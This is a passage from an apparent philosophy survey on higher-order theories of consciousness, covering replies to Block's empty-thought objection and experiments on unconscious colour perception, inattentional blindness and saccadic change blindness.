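Rosenthal and Weisberg give up claim 4. They hold that Ann is in a conscious state, her perception of red, even though this perception does not exist. They borrow an example from Harman, in which Macbeth is in a sense aware of a dagger before him, although there is no dagger. The dagger is a "merely intentional object", meaning that it is only what his experience is about. They say Ann can likewise be aware of a perception that is only what her thought is about. They think the transitivity principle requires only this kind of awareness.

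We say that Macbeth sees a dagger even though there is no dagger. But Block's fourth claim is about *being in* a state, and that seems different. You can hunt a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist, but you can't ride one. Rosenthal holds that "is in a conscious state" works like "hunts a unicorn", so someone can be in a conscious state without being in the state they are aware of. Most people would probably think it works more like "rides a unicorn". They would say that Ann seems to herself to be seeing red, and leave open whether she is in any conscious state.

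Brown mentions another problem in a note. If Ann's non-existent perception is conscious, we have to explain why the conscious perception isn't *always* non-existent, since people who really are seeing red have the same thought as Ann. Weisberg and Rosenthal come close to accepting that it always is. On the interpretation of the theory they consider best, the object of the thought is merely intentional in every case, even when the thought is accurate. A real perception of red would then fit the description in the thought, but its existence would not affect what the experience was like.

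They also suggest that no higher-order thought is really empty. Ann's thought is about herself, and she exists. She must also be in some mental state, which we could regard as the one her thought misdescribes. Rosenthal has therefore called the distinction between misrepresentation and empty cases arbitrary in an important way. The point about Ann herself is convincing, but it is much less plausible that there is always a misdescribed state. If Ann is listening to a trumpet and worrying about her rent, nothing seems to make either state the one she mistakes for seeing red.

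Berger replies that consciousness is a property of people, not of their mental states. Like Rosenthal, he denies that a higher-order thought changes the perception it is about. He holds that the thought makes a person aware of *herself* as being in a certain state. Ann must exist to have the thought, but she can be aware of herself as being in a state she is not in, just as someone can be aware of a red apple as green. On this view, Ann is conscious because she is aware of herself as seeing red, and her consciousness does not have to belong to any of her mental states.

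If being in a conscious state is only a matter of how a person is aware of herself, then claim 4 is false, and Berger can reject it without attributing real properties to non-existent states. He can still say that a toothache is conscious at noon and unconscious at one o'clock, meaning that the person is aware of herself as having it at noon but not at one. He allows that we may also call Ann's non-existent perception conscious, as we call Santa Claus jolly, and doubts that any evidence could favour one way of speaking over the other.

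Berger's reply removes the contradiction but relies heavily on the idea of how things seem. In a later paper, *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists*, Berger argues that the theory can explain how higher-order thoughts produce such seemings, which Jesse Mulder had denied. Mulder's objection is important because "seems" can mean either that Ann represents herself as seeing red or that it is *like* seeing red for her. Her thought guarantees the first, but Berger needs the second, and someone who agrees with Block will not accept that a thought alone is enough for that.

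### The higher-order state as the conscious state

Brown gives up claim 2. He holds that Ann is in a conscious state, that the state exists, and that it is her higher-order thought. He calls the view HOROR theory, for "higher-order representation of a representation". It depends on distinguishing two senses of "conscious". A state is *state-conscious* if a suitable higher-order state represents it, and *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like for its subject to be in it. On this view, claim 2 is true of state-consciousness but not of phenomenal consciousness.

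When you ordinarily look at a tomato, your perception of red is state-conscious because you represent yourself as having it. Your representation of yourself as seeing red is phenomenally conscious, though you are not aware of having that representation. Ann has the phenomenally conscious state but no state-conscious one. Brown's theory is not self-representational, because Ann's higher-order state represents *her* as seeing red and does not represent itself.

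Brown admits that it is counterintuitive to deny phenomenal consciousness to first-order states. If he is right, your body's registering of a stubbed toe is never phenomenally conscious, even when you are in agony. He compares this with the discovery that there is no absolute simultaneity, which was at least as surprising, and argues that intuition should give way if the evidence supports the theory. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists accepted relativity because it made successful predictions, whereas Brown's case rests mainly on how his theory handles empty thoughts and explains why experiences are *for* their subjects. He argues that an experience is like something for you because you represent yourself as having it. He thinks Block's notion of awareness, on which a state represents itself just because you are in it, explains this less well.

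Weisberg and Rosenthal object that, on the version of the theory in Brown's 2025 book, there is never anything it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. They find this an odd result for a theory of consciousness, since conscious pains are among the clearest examples of phenomenally conscious states. They concede that the disagreement may be terminological. Both sides posit the same first-order and higher-order states and agree that the higher-order state determines how things seem, but they differ over which of the two to call conscious.

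This difference is partly verbal, but it matters to the argument from the transitivity principle. Brown accepts that whenever people consciously see anything, they are in phenomenally conscious states of which they are in no way aware. Anyone who accepted the principle as common sense will resist this. Brown answers that having the experience consists in being aware of oneself as being in other states, so he keeps the awareness but changes its object.

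### Whether the replies change the subject

In *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, Farrell develops in detail Block's charge that Weisberg abuses the notion of what-it-is-like-ness. His version of the argument concerns a single state, such as a migraine. Suppose that you have no migraine but have a higher-order thought that you do, so that your migraine counts as conscious. If it is conscious, there is something it is like for you to have it, so what it is like to have a migraine is occurring in you. But then you *have* a migraine, which contradicts the supposition that you don't.

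Rosenthal and Weisberg would deny the last step. Farrell calls theirs a "loose" reading of "what it is like", because it allows what it is like to have a migraine to occur without a migraine. The "tight" reading, which he takes to be standard, rules this out. He also thinks that, in standard usage, there is something it is like for you to have a migraine even when you don't have one, which helps to explain why you try to avoid migraines. Similarly, there is some time it takes Rihanna to run a mile, whether or not she is running. Rosenthal, however, says that there is something it is like for you to be in a state only when it seems to you that you are in it. Farrell concludes that Rosenthal and Weisberg have answered a different argument from the one Block gave. A higher-order theorist may use "what it is like" in a special sense, but explaining what it is like in that sense is no more ambitious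 than explaining state-consciousness.

The point about Rihanna is correct but not very damaging, since Rosenthal could avoid the unusual wording by saying that what it is like to have a migraine is *occurring* in you. The tight reading matters more. It is very plausible for pain, because many people think that feeling exactly as if you were in pain just is being in pain. It is less plausible for other states, since you can feel exactly as if you remembered locking the door when you don't remember doing so. Farrell's examples are therefore better evidence about pains than about conscious states in general.

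Weisberg (2011) replies to Block by distinguishing two readings of "phenomenal consciousness". On the "moderate" reading it just means experience, such as seeing a colour or feeling a pain. On the "zealous" reading it means something distinct from any cognitive, intentional or functional property. Weisberg thinks the higher-order theory is incoherent only on the zealous reading, which he thinks nobody should accept. Farrell points out that we can use the phrase without taking a position on awareness or the nature of consciousness. This neutral use seems the fairest way to introduce the topic, and it does not favour Weisberg. Neither side can then settle by definition whether an empty thought is enough for an experience.

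Gottlieb (2020), in *On ambitious higher-order theories of consciousness*, tries to answer Farrell without using the loose reading. He denies that your non-existent migraine is conscious. "A conscious state" may mean a state that has the property of being conscious, or a state in virtue of which there is something it is like for its subject. Following Berger, Gottlieb holds that only subjects have the property of being conscious, so no state is conscious in the first sense. Following Brown, he holds that the higher-order state is conscious in the second sense. What it is like for you to seem to have a migraine therefore belongs with the higher-order state, which you really are in, so Farrell's contradiction does not arise.

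Farrell might say that this too changes the subject, because most philosophers think of consciousness as a property of experiences. Gottlieb replies that Farrell has misstated Nagel's definition. Nagel wrote about what it takes for an *organism* to have conscious states, whereas Farrell's version is about what it takes for a *state* to be conscious. Gottlieb also names two critics of the higher-order theory, Jeff Speaks and Alex Byrne, who have doubts about treating consciousness as a property of experiences. If the theory's critics can raise these doubts without changing the subject, its defenders can too.

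Gottlieb shows that a higher-order theorist can answer Farrell's argument and still be talking about phenomenal consciousness, but his answer abandons the usual transitivity principle. He replaces it with the claim that a subject is phenomenally conscious if and only if she is aware of herself as being in some first-order state. This claim does not imply that the first-order state is conscious. He thinks we call a migraine conscious because it is the state we seem to be in, and that we cannot tell by introspection whether the migraine or our awareness of it makes it like something for us. This reasonably explains why we talk this way, but the original principle was appealing because of the thought that awareness of a pain makes the pain itself conscious.

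### Relational and non-relational readings

Block's argument has led higher-order theorists to separate two theories that are easy to confuse. On the relational theory, a first-order state is phenomenally conscious because it stands in the right relation to a higher-order state, so both must exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines higher-order theories this way. On the non-relational theory, a suitable higher-order state is enough, and what it is like depends only on how that state represents its subject. Rosenthal often calls consciousness relational, but in a passage that Berger quotes he says that a state's being conscious is "not strictly speaking a relational property". He uses the term for convenience and to stress that consciousness is not intrinsic.

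The relational reading has the advantage of allowing toothaches themselves to be conscious, and it fits the transitivity principle as most people understand it. But a theorist who accepts it has to deny that people like Ann have any experience, as Wilberg does, allow them only a partial one, or find a reason why nobody could be in Ann's position. Although these options are coherent, each makes what it is like for Ann depend on something that doesn't affect how she represents her own mind. Higher-order theorists had hoped to explain what it is like by how people represent their own minds.

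The non-relational reading deals with Ann easily, since what it is like for her is the same as what it is like for someone who is seeing red. But a higher-order theorist who adopts it can no longer explain consciousness by a relation between two unconscious states, and must instead appeal to a single state with the right content. That makes the theory look like its first-order rivals. Tye thinks a state is conscious because it represents red in the right way, and Brown thinks a state is conscious because it represents its subject as seeing red. If it is puzzling how representing a tomato could be like anything, it is not obvious why representing oneself as seeing a tomato should be less puzzling. Brown's best answer is that only representing oneself as seeing something explains why an experience is like something *for* someone.

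On the non-relational reading, the higher-order state must also account for all the richness of experience without help from the senses. Gottlieb notes that thinking about the Eiffel Tower is very different from seeing it, so it is hard to explain how a thought alone could give someone who isn't perceiving the tower the experience of seeing it. He suggests that the higher-order state might represent its subject partly as a picture does. This would make the richness easier to explain, but it would give up the main advantage of Rosenthal's theory over theories of inner perception, which is that the higher-order state can be an ordinary thought.

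Lane and Liang argue that using the relational reading for ordinary cases and the non-relational reading for empty cases would bring no empirical or explanatory advantage. They call these readings the "two-component" and "one-component" versions of Rosenthal's theory. Their conclusion seems right for the empty case, because if one component is enough for Ann's experience, it should be enough for everyone's.

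If higher-order content alone fixes what an experience is like, phenomenal character lies in how people represent themselves, and is neither intrinsic to the first-order state nor a relation between that state and another. Someone looking at a tomato could lose the perception of red and, as long as the higher-order thought that they were seeing red remained, it would still be like seeing red for them.

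Brown thinks his theory captures the intuition that consciousness is intrinsic, since it implies that a phenomenally conscious state cannot occur without being phenomenally conscious. But this shows only that being conscious is *essential* to the higher-order state. Whether it is also intrinsic depends, as with Kriegel's complex, on whether an isolated duplicate of that state would still represent anything.

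The content of a higher-order thought may also involve relations between qualities. On Rosenthal's view, Ann's thought ascribes to her a state with a certain place in the quality space, closer to orange than to green. Even if she is in no such state, what the thought ascribes to her depends on how that quality is related to others. Someone who adopts the non-relational reading of higher-order theory can therefore keep a relational analysis of sensory quality, and gives up only the claim that an experience requires a first-order state for the subject to be aware of.

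## Experiments on whether sensory quality and awareness come apart

Ann, who thinks she is seeing red but is in no visual state, is imaginary. But if a sensation and the awareness of it are separate states, experimenters should be able to find real people who have a sensation with a certain quality without being aware of it, or who are aware of themselves as having a different sensation from the one they have.

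Rosenthal predicts that sensations often occur without awareness, and his theory allows awareness to be mistaken. Philosophers who think consciousness is essential to sensory quality must deny both possibilities. They can accept that a person's brain may respond differently to blue and to green when the person consciously sees neither, but they must say that these responses have no sensory quality. Coleman, who thinks an ache's quality is intrinsic but not always felt, would agree with Rosenthal that sensory quality can occur without awareness. So these experiments mainly test whether sensory quality is always conscious, not whether it is intrinsic.

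### Unseen colours

A white page looks yellowish by candlelight, yet we still judge that the paper is white. We can distinguish the colour of a surface from the colour of the light it reflects. Norman, Akins and colleagues (2014), in *Colour constancy for an unseen surface*, investigated which of these colours people register when they don't consciously see an object. They flashed a coloured disc on a screen for 12.5 or 37.5 milliseconds. Fifty milliseconds after the disc appeared, they showed a ring around where it had been. A well-timed ring masks the disc, so people don't notice it. The disc may still *prime* them, affecting how quickly they respond to the ring.

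The simulated lighting resembled direct sunlight when the disc appeared, then average daylight when the ring appeared. The disc sent the same light to the eye as a green ring did, but under the disc's lighting, a blue surface would reflect that light. Participants had to identify the ring's colour as quickly as they could. The disc sped up their responses to blue rings and slowed their responses to green ones, whereas it should have helped with green rings if only the light reaching the eye mattered. Their visual systems had apparently computed the colour of the disc's surface.

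Norman and colleagues ran this experiment with ten people and then varied it with two new groups of ten. In one variation, the lighting changed on only some trials, so participants could not learn to expect the change. In the other, the ring had dark coloured borders, so the disc and the ring no longer contrasted with their surroundings in the same way. The priming effect occurred in both variations. In the table, a positive advantage means that the disc primed people by its surface colour.

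| Version | Advantage, 12.5 ms disc | Advantage, 37.5 ms disc | Detection score, 12.5 ms disc | Detection score, 37.5 ms disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ms | 31.4 ms | −0.006 | 0.186 |
| Unpredictable lighting | 69.5 ms | 43.6 ms | 0.000 | 0.159 |
| Bordered rings | 14.2 ms | 28.9 ms | −0.057 | 0.038 |

The detection scores come from a later stage, when the same people tried to say whether a disc had appeared. The experimenters had shown them the sequence in slow motion, so they knew what to look for. A score of zero means someone did no better than chance. None of the averages differed significantly from zero, but two people in each of the first two groups could detect the longer discs. With only ten people in a group, the scores for the longer discs are weak evidence that nobody saw them. The results for the shorter discs are much more convincing, because nobody could detect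 those discs and they still primed people's responses.

A fourth group of ten matched the colours of discs that stayed visible for almost two seconds. They compensated for most of the change in lighting when they had to make the ring look as if it were cut from the same paper as the disc, but not at all when they had to match only hue and saturation. Adaptation in the retina probably doesn't explain the priming, because it should have affected both kinds of match.

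Small studies of masked priming do not always replicate. *Unconscious semantic priming from pictures under backward masking and continuous flash suppression* reports that an attempt with 59 participants failed to reproduce a masked-picture effect found in two earlier studies. An earlier colour experiment seems to conflict with Norman's. In it, a masked white disc acted more like a green disc than a blue one, although people confused it more easily with blue, which suggests that the physical light mattered more than the perceived colour. Norman and colleagues reply that the white disc did not match either ring in surface colour or reflected light, so something else, such as contrast, may have caused the effect. Their own result is stronger than its small samples suggest, because it recurred in three separate groups.

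Norman and colleagues conclude that colour perception can occur without prior colour *sensation*, by which they mean a conscious experience of something like the colour of the reflected light. Rosenthal goes further and argues that the disc primed the ring because the two perceptions matched in quality, and that the unconscious perception of the disc must therefore have had that quality.

Priming does not require a match in quality, however. Beauny, de Heering and colleagues (2020), in *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images*, describe an experiment by Anthony Marcel in which a masked colour *word* sped up people's responses to a patch of that colour. Perceiving the word "blue" need not have the same quality as perceiving something blue. The word can speed up the response if it and the patch both prepare the person to answer "blue". The disc might have primed people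 in the same way once their visual systems had classified it as blue. Something in the visual system must still have distinguished the disc from a green one, but the priming doesn't show that it was the property that distinguishes conscious experiences of blue from those of green.

### Finer than people can say

Rosenthal also cites experiments in which people consciously see a stimulus but respond to more detail than they seem to be aware of. In experiments Diana Raffman reported in 2011, participants looked at pairs of adjacent colour patches. Some pairs were identical and others differed by less than participants could consciously notice. The wavelengths gradually increased over the series. Whenever participants judged two patches to be the same, a disc appeared and they adjusted its hue to match the pair. Their settings "progressed more or less systematically" with the wavelengths. Rosenthal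 concludes that the participants' conscious perceptions had unconscious qualitative aspects, which guided the matching.

The progression can be explained without unconscious qualities. Raffman's participants judged that the two patches in each pair were the same, but the settings changed from one pair to the next. Like someone who looks at hens with 47 and 48 speckles, they may have had slightly different conscious experiences without noticing the difference. Someone who thinks that every sensory quality is conscious can accept this if they don't also claim that we always notice differences between our experiences.

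Rosenthal would say that if what it was like did not seem to change, it did not change, because he thinks what an experience is like is just how it appears to its subject. But the experiment was supposed to support the separation of quality from appearance. Without assuming Rosenthal's view, Raffman's result shows that people's matches can reveal differences they miss when judging sameness, but it does not settle whether those differences are conscious.

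Beauny and colleagues showed 45 psychology students black-and-white photographs of open country and of highways. A specially built display showed each picture for between a few microseconds and 15 milliseconds, so no mask was necessary. The students first rated whether they had seen nothing, had seen something they couldn't identify, or had identified the type of scene. In a second phase, they had to choose between "natural" and "urban" on every trial before giving the same rating. The trials on which students said they had identified the scene could not account for all their correct choices, so they must have had some information about scenes they said they couldn't identify.

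This is a better test than comparing accuracy with average visibility, since a few clearly seen pictures could raise the average accuracy. But a student who says "I saw something but couldn't identify it" may have consciously seen some pale horizontal bands, which are more common in open country, and used them to guess correctly. The experiment gives some evidence that people can *categorise* a scene without being aware of its category, but this is not the same as having an unconscious sensory quality.

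### Does "no" mean "unseen"?

The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that psychologists have shown that anyone perceives anything unconsciously. One reason is that someone who only faintly saw a stimulus may say that they did not see it, because they are unsure or don't want to be wrong. If they then guess its colour correctly, they may be using a weak conscious perception. Phillips also questions whether a person who has no conscious experience of a stimulus perceives it at all, or whether only some part of their visual system responds to it.

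Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell that a stimulus is present from how willing they are to say so. Let *H* be the proportion of trials with a stimulus on which people say "yes", and *FA* the proportion of trials without one on which they say "yes". The function *z* converts each proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

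Bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A d′ of zero means people cannot tell whether the stimulus is there, and a positive *c* means they are biased towards saying "no". For example, if they say "yes" on 71% of trials with a stimulus and 7.3% of trials without one, the two *z* values are about 0.55 and −1.45. So d′ is about 2.0 and *c* about 0.45, which means they are good at detecting the stimulus but cautious about reporting it.

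Nartker, Firestone, Phillips and colleagues (2025) reported such a pattern in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. In inattentional blindness, people who are concentrating on one thing fail to report something else in plain view. For example, about half of viewers counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers usually ask whether people noticed anything unusual and assume that those who say "no" were unaware of the object. Nartker and colleagues added questions about the object's features. In some of their five experiments, they also asked the usual question of people who had been shown no object, to measure how often people say "yes" when no object appeared. More than 25,000 people took part, each completing one critical trial.

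In the first experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared near the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these 107 had to choose which side the line had been on, 63.6% were right (d′ = 0.51). In the second experiment, people who denied noticing a line were better than chance at reporting its colour (d′ = 0.38). In the third, the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing were still better than chance at locating the line (d′ = 0.34).

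The last two experiments used a shape that moved across the display for five seconds while participants counted how often squares bounced off the display's edges. In the final experiment, people who denied noticing the shape could report its colour and form slightly better than chance (d′ = 0.12 and 0.23), but not which side it had been on. Participants leaned towards answering "no" in all three experiments that measured bias. The example above, with *c* at 0.45, uses the figures from the final one.

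These results are group averages. We would expect a success rate of 63.6% if about 27% of the people who denied noticing the line knew where it was and the rest guessed. Even so, the results make it unsafe to infer that someone had no conscious experience of an object just because they denied noticing anything unusual.

It is much less clear that these people *were* conscious of what they denied noticing. The measures d′ and *c* describe how people's answers relate to the stimulus, not whether there was anything it was like to have the information behind those answers. An unconscious perception of the red line could also have helped people guess where it was. Nartker and colleagues acknowledge this and call their own interpretation tentative. They favour it because they think a voluntary judgement about a stimulus is evidence of conscious processing unless there is a compelling reason to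 think otherwise.

Phillips's concern about cautious reports is a sensible starting point when the original question is as vague as whether someone noticed "anything unusual". It is less persuasive for Norman's short discs, because participants were looking for those discs and the detection score allowed for any reluctance to say "yes". The concern therefore does little to undermine the priming result, though Phillips can still ask whether the participants themselves perceived the discs.

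Beauny's experiment is more vulnerable because the students decided for themselves how sure they had to be before saying they had identified a scene, and cautious students would have classed some conscious glimpses as unidentified. *Visual processing*, a study of masked digits, proposes a stricter standard, on which results are evidence of perception without awareness only if a model that uses conscious evidence alone cannot explain them. In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could tell which way two lines were out of alignment when the misalignment was invisible to them, and measured visibility with a task designed to exclude such bias. The lines were either masked or shown for only one to three milliseconds. The team found some signs of perception without awareness but "no conclusive evidence thereof". Rosenthal cites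 this study as having findings similar to Beauny's, but its conclusion is much more cautious.

### Rosenthal's double-standard argument

Suppose that some people do respond to colours without any awareness of them. An intrinsic theorist can say that the responses come from brain processes that are not mental, and so have no sensory quality. Rosenthal objects that this applies a double standard. His argument runs as follows:

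1. If non-mental processing explains unconscious discrimination, it could explain conscious discrimination just as well.
2. In that case, conscious sensory qualities would do nothing to help us tell things apart.
3. But they do help us tell things apart.
4. So non-mental processing does not explain unconscious discrimination. Sensory qualities explain it in both cases.

The argument has some force against the view that the same process guides conscious and unconscious responses, but a quality appears only in the conscious ones. If that process alone lets you catch a ball, it is hard to see what the quality adds.

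The first premise is doubtful, however. Unconscious and conscious discrimination might depend on partly different processes, so a process that isn't needed for unconscious discrimination may still contribute to conscious discrimination. The two certainly differ in accuracy. The people who denied noticing Nartker's red line could locate it only slightly better than chance, whereas people who consciously see a red line on a plain background can almost always say where it is. A process that explains the first group's performance may not be enough to explain the second group's much greater accuracy.

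The second premise also fails if sensory qualities are physical. Block thinks that a visual state may need feedback between brain areas to be conscious. If a conscious quality is a kind of brain activity that includes such feedback, it can cause a person to pick out a tomato, even if briefer activity without feedback can sometimes produce a correct guess. Rosenthal could still ask why only the longer activity should count as having a quality. But that question is about which kinds of activity have qualities, and it does not show that the longer activity has no effects.

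Rosenthal's better argument is that it is simpler to suppose that the same qualities operate in both conscious and unconscious perception. His theory gives each quality a place in a quality space whether or not it is conscious. This leads to the testable prediction that an unconscious perception of red should be closer to one of orange than to one of green.

Parreira Rodrigues, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Feature-Tuning of Priming by Masked and Unmasked Stimuli*, looked for this structure. Participants identified a coloured target after a brief coloured prime. When they could see the prime, they responded more slowly the further its colour was from the target's in a standard colour space. Distances calculated from these reaction times had a correlation above 0.9 with people's similarity ratings. When the prime was masked, reaction times were about the same for every pair of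 colours, so they no longer showed this structure.

This is evidence against Rosenthal, though not yet strong evidence, because the similarity his theory predicts did not appear. If the masked primes had no effect on people at all, we can't learn from the experiment how unconscious qualities are ordered. The researchers also made the prime visible or invisible by changing the delay between prime and target, which might affect priming for reasons unrelated to awareness. To refute Rosenthal, they would need masked colours that reliably affect responses, as Norman's did, but in a different pattern from visible colours.

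### Changes during eye movements

When people look at a picture, their eyes jump from one point to another. During these jumps, called saccades, the visual cortex receives almost no input from the retina. In 1996 John Grimes reported experiments in which he changed pictures during saccades, and people often failed to notice. In the case that most impresses Rosenthal, a prominent item near the centre of the picture changed from green to red, and 18% of participants missed the change.

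Rosenthal thinks the misrepresentation that Neander and Levine had imagined occurred in these participants. Once their eyes stopped moving, light from the red item reached the retina, so the visual cortex must have responded to red. But they reported no change, so presumably they were still aware of themselves as seeing green.

The last step is uncertain. Someone can fail to notice a change from green to red because they still seem to see green, or because they now consciously see red and have forgotten that the item was green. You can fail to notice that a friend has shaved off his moustache without seeming to see a moustache. To decide between these explanations, we need to know which colour people think they are seeing after they miss a change.

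A team that included Rosenthal set out to repeat Grimes's work, testing people at the University of Florida and at Lingnan University in Hong Kong. *Detecting changes in visual scenes during saccades* (Odegaard, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment. The team showed 100 new images to 42 people, 21 at each university, and told them to remember as many details as possible and report any change they noticed. In half of the images, one object changed during a saccade. *Change detection and saccades* (2025), which gives a fuller account, reports that people missed about half of the changes. After missing a change, they were about equally likely to choose the old or the new feature as the one they had been aware of. In a second experiment, people more often noticed changes that altered the meaning of a scene or made an object out of place.

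We would expect an even split if people were guessing, but also if half of them still seemed to see the old feature while the other half saw the new one and had forgotten the old. Where people looked helps to separate these explanations. People who missed a change were more likely to choose the old feature if they did not look at the changed item again, and the new one if they did. Guessing alone would not produce this difference, although some of the answers may have been guesses.

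The difference does not favour mistaken awareness either. The clearest example of mistaken awareness would be a person who looks straight at a red item and still seems to see green, but looking straight at the changed item made people less likely to choose the old feature. People who did not look back may have remembered what they saw when they last looked. They would have seen the new feature only from the corner of the eye, if at all, so they may have had no clear perception of it for their awareness to misrepresent. The simplest explanation of the gaze data is that people tended to report whatever they had last looked at directly.

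Rosenthal says the replication demonstrates that awareness often retains the old feature. But people in these experiments chose their answers afterwards, and a memory of having seen green can explain choosing green as well as a continuing appearance of green can. He also calls it implausible that awareness switches to the new feature without people noticing the change. But on about half of the trials where people missed the change, they chose the new feature, which suggests that awareness often does switch unnoticed.

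Research on vision across eye movements supports an explanation in terms of memory and comparison. *The Blanking Effect on Detecting Changes in Natural Scenes across Saccades* notes that people become much better at detecting a change if the screen goes blank for a moment after the eye movement, so they had kept the information about the earlier scene. The visual system may normally treat the world as unchanged and compare it with memory only when there is strong evidence of a change. Henderson, in *The Role of Fixation Position in Detecting Scene Changes Across Saccades*, likewise reports that people sometimes missed a change at first but noticed it when they looked at the same place again.

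Rosenthal's argument also assumes that the first-order state after the saccade is only a perception of red. But the visual system may combine what it registers before and after an eye movement. *Transsaccadic integration operates independently in different feature dimensions* reports an experiment in which an object changed while 36 people moved their eyes, and they then estimated the feature they had last perceived. How far they combined the feature's old and new values was related to whether they detected the change. If the first-order state partly records the old colour, someone who seems to see that colour may be representing their own state accurately.

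There is better evidence that people register some changes without being aware of them. Henderson found in *Eye movements and visual memory* that people looked longer at changed objects even when they did not report a change. Their visual systems must have retained something about the old object and compared it with the new one. This supports Rosenthal's claim that much perceptual processing is unconscious, but it does not show that anyone was aware of the old object while perceiving the new one.

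A better experiment would test Rosenthal's prediction that someone who perceives red but is aware of seeing green would sincerely report green and yet be primed for red. An experimenter could change an item from green to red during a saccade, wait until the person was looking straight at it, and then ask for its present colour and measure priming on the same trial. If people said "green" more often than guessing would explain, and red primed them just as strongly on those trials as on other trials, memory would be a much less plausible explanation.

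### Experience without a matching sensory state

Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, look for real people who, like Ann, have experiences that their sensory states don't seem to explain. They assume, as many neuroscientists do, that first-order visual states depend on activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain and higher-order states on activity in the prefrontal cortex.

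Their most dramatic example is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people have vivid hallucinations of faces, objects or patterns after damage that includes the primary visual cortex (V1). These patients think clearly and know that what they see isn't real, so there is little reason to dismiss their descriptions. First-order theorists who think conscious vision requires feedback to V1, as Block has been inclined to, cannot easily explain these hallucinations.

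The patients are less like Ann than this suggests. None had lost the whole visual cortex, and Lau and Brown agree that the remaining areas could represent faces and shapes. They even think these areas are a better place to locate first-order states than V1. The hallucinations therefore count against a particular theory about V1, but they give no reason to believe that the patients lacked first-order states. Lau and Brown reply that Block would then have to explain what is biologically special about activity in those areas, since some of it is unconscious. That is a fair demand, but a more complete first-order theory could meet it.

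Lau and Brown's second example comes from experiments by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues in 2011. Participants paid attention to one part of a display, and the experimenters showed stronger patterns in the other part so that d′ was the same for both. Participants reported seeing a pattern more often in the unattended part, whether or not one was there. In another task, they rated the unattended patterns as more visible, although they were no better at judging which way those patterns tilted. Giving participants feedback on every trial and encouraging them to avoid bias did not remove the effect. Lau and Brown conclude that the unattended patterns seemed more vivid than the first-order states could explain.

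Rahnev's explanation is that attention makes the visual signal less variable, while people use a single threshold for both parts of the display. Suppose that the attended signal averages 0 without a pattern and 1 with one, and has a standard deviation of 1. The corresponding averages for the unattended signal are 0 and 2, and its standard deviation is 2. In both cases, the averages are one standard deviation apart, so d′ is 1. If people say "yes" whenever the signal exceeds 1.5, they will detect about 31% of attended patterns and 60% of unattended ones. When there is no pattern, they will say "yes" about 7% of the time in the attended part and 23% in the unattended part.

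Lau and Brown argue that the threshold is higher-order, because the brain must take account of how its own signals vary in order to set it. But a mechanism can be adjusted to a signal without representing it. A smoke alarm set by its makers to ignore ordinary cooking fumes does not represent its own readings. A first-order theorist can also point out that, in this model, the unattended signal is higher on many trials, since d′ measures the signal *relative to* its variability. If vividness depends on the signal's momentary strength, the first-order state can explain why unattended patterns look more visible. In a follow-up study, brain scans showed no difference in the average activity of early visual areas when attention was low, but equal averages are compatible with greater variation from trial to trial.

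The third example is ordinary peripheral vision, which seems colourful and detailed although the retina sends the brain much less information from the edges of the visual field than from the centre. Lau and Brown concede that this is their least decisive example, since it relies on introspection and people may disagree about how their peripheral vision seems. People might also *think* their peripheral vision is more detailed than it is because any part of the scene looks clear as soon as they turn their eyes to it.

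None of the three examples is a clear case of experience without a first-order state, but together they suggest that how vivid an experience seems depends on more than how much information the senses supply. Brown (2012), in *The myth of phenomenological overflow*, adds evidence from experiments by Lau, in which magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex made people less certain that they had seen something but no worse at discriminating it. Brown thinks the stimulation changed people's awareness of their visual state but not the state itself. Block replies that it may have affected only their ability to judge and report an experience that was still there.

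The same disagreement arises over George Sperling's 1960 experiment. He briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They said they had seen all twelve but could name only three or four. When a tone sounded just after the letters vanished, indicating which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row. They did not know in advance which row they would need, so they must have briefly retained information about most of the letters.

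Block thinks that people consciously experienced all the specific letter shapes, and that their experience contained more than they could report. Rosenthal thinks that the first-order state represented the specific shapes but that people were aware of most of them only as letters. Higher-order theorists disagree about what this would be like. Brown compares it to seeing a group of blurry objects, whereas Lau and Brown suggest that people may represent themselves as *vividly* seeing twelve letters without representing which letters they are. A theory compatible with both descriptions gains little support from the experiment. Block's view doesn't gain much either, because both sides accept a high-capacity visual store and a low-capacity reporting system, and disagree only about which of them determines what the experience is like.

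### From dissociation to intrinsic character

If Norman's disc did give people an unconscious sensation with the quality blue, then sensory quality does not require consciousness. But the quality could still be intrinsic, since we would expect a sensation to keep an intrinsic quality whether or not anyone is aware of it. The finding also would not support the quality-space analysis over an intrinsic one. Priming reveals a sensation's effects, and both accounts imply that sensations of blue and green can differ in their effects.

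If researchers never found a sensory quality without awareness, that would not settle the matter either. Every quality might be conscious by nature, but it might instead be that the brain always produces awareness along with the quality, or that awareness is part of what makes a state a sensation of blue. Only the first explanation makes consciousness intrinsic to the quality.

It is even harder to get evidence about what an experience is like. Where people's reports differ from their discriminations, Rosenthal holds that the experience is as they report it, while Block allows that it may follow the sensory state. More reports and discriminations of the same kind will not change either philosopher's mind. Block instead offers a "mesh" argument, that we should prefer the theory which best fits the psychological and brain evidence taken together. He thinks this favours the view that people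 experience more than they can report. Lau and Brown use the same form of argument to reach the opposite conclusion, because they include the reports of hallucinating patients and inattentive observers in the evidence a theory must fit.

An argument of this kind could still succeed if the evidence were more extreme. If someone described vivid colours in detail while their prefrontal cortex was completely inactive, higher-order theorists would have to locate higher-order thoughts elsewhere in the brain or reject the description. If someone lost the entire visual cortex and kept describing new, vivid visual experiences, first-order theorists would face a similar choice. The second case would be good evidence that phenomenal character is not intrinsic to first-order visual states, though it might still be intrinsic to whatever state the person had instead.

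## Pain: whether it can go unfelt and what makes it unpleasant

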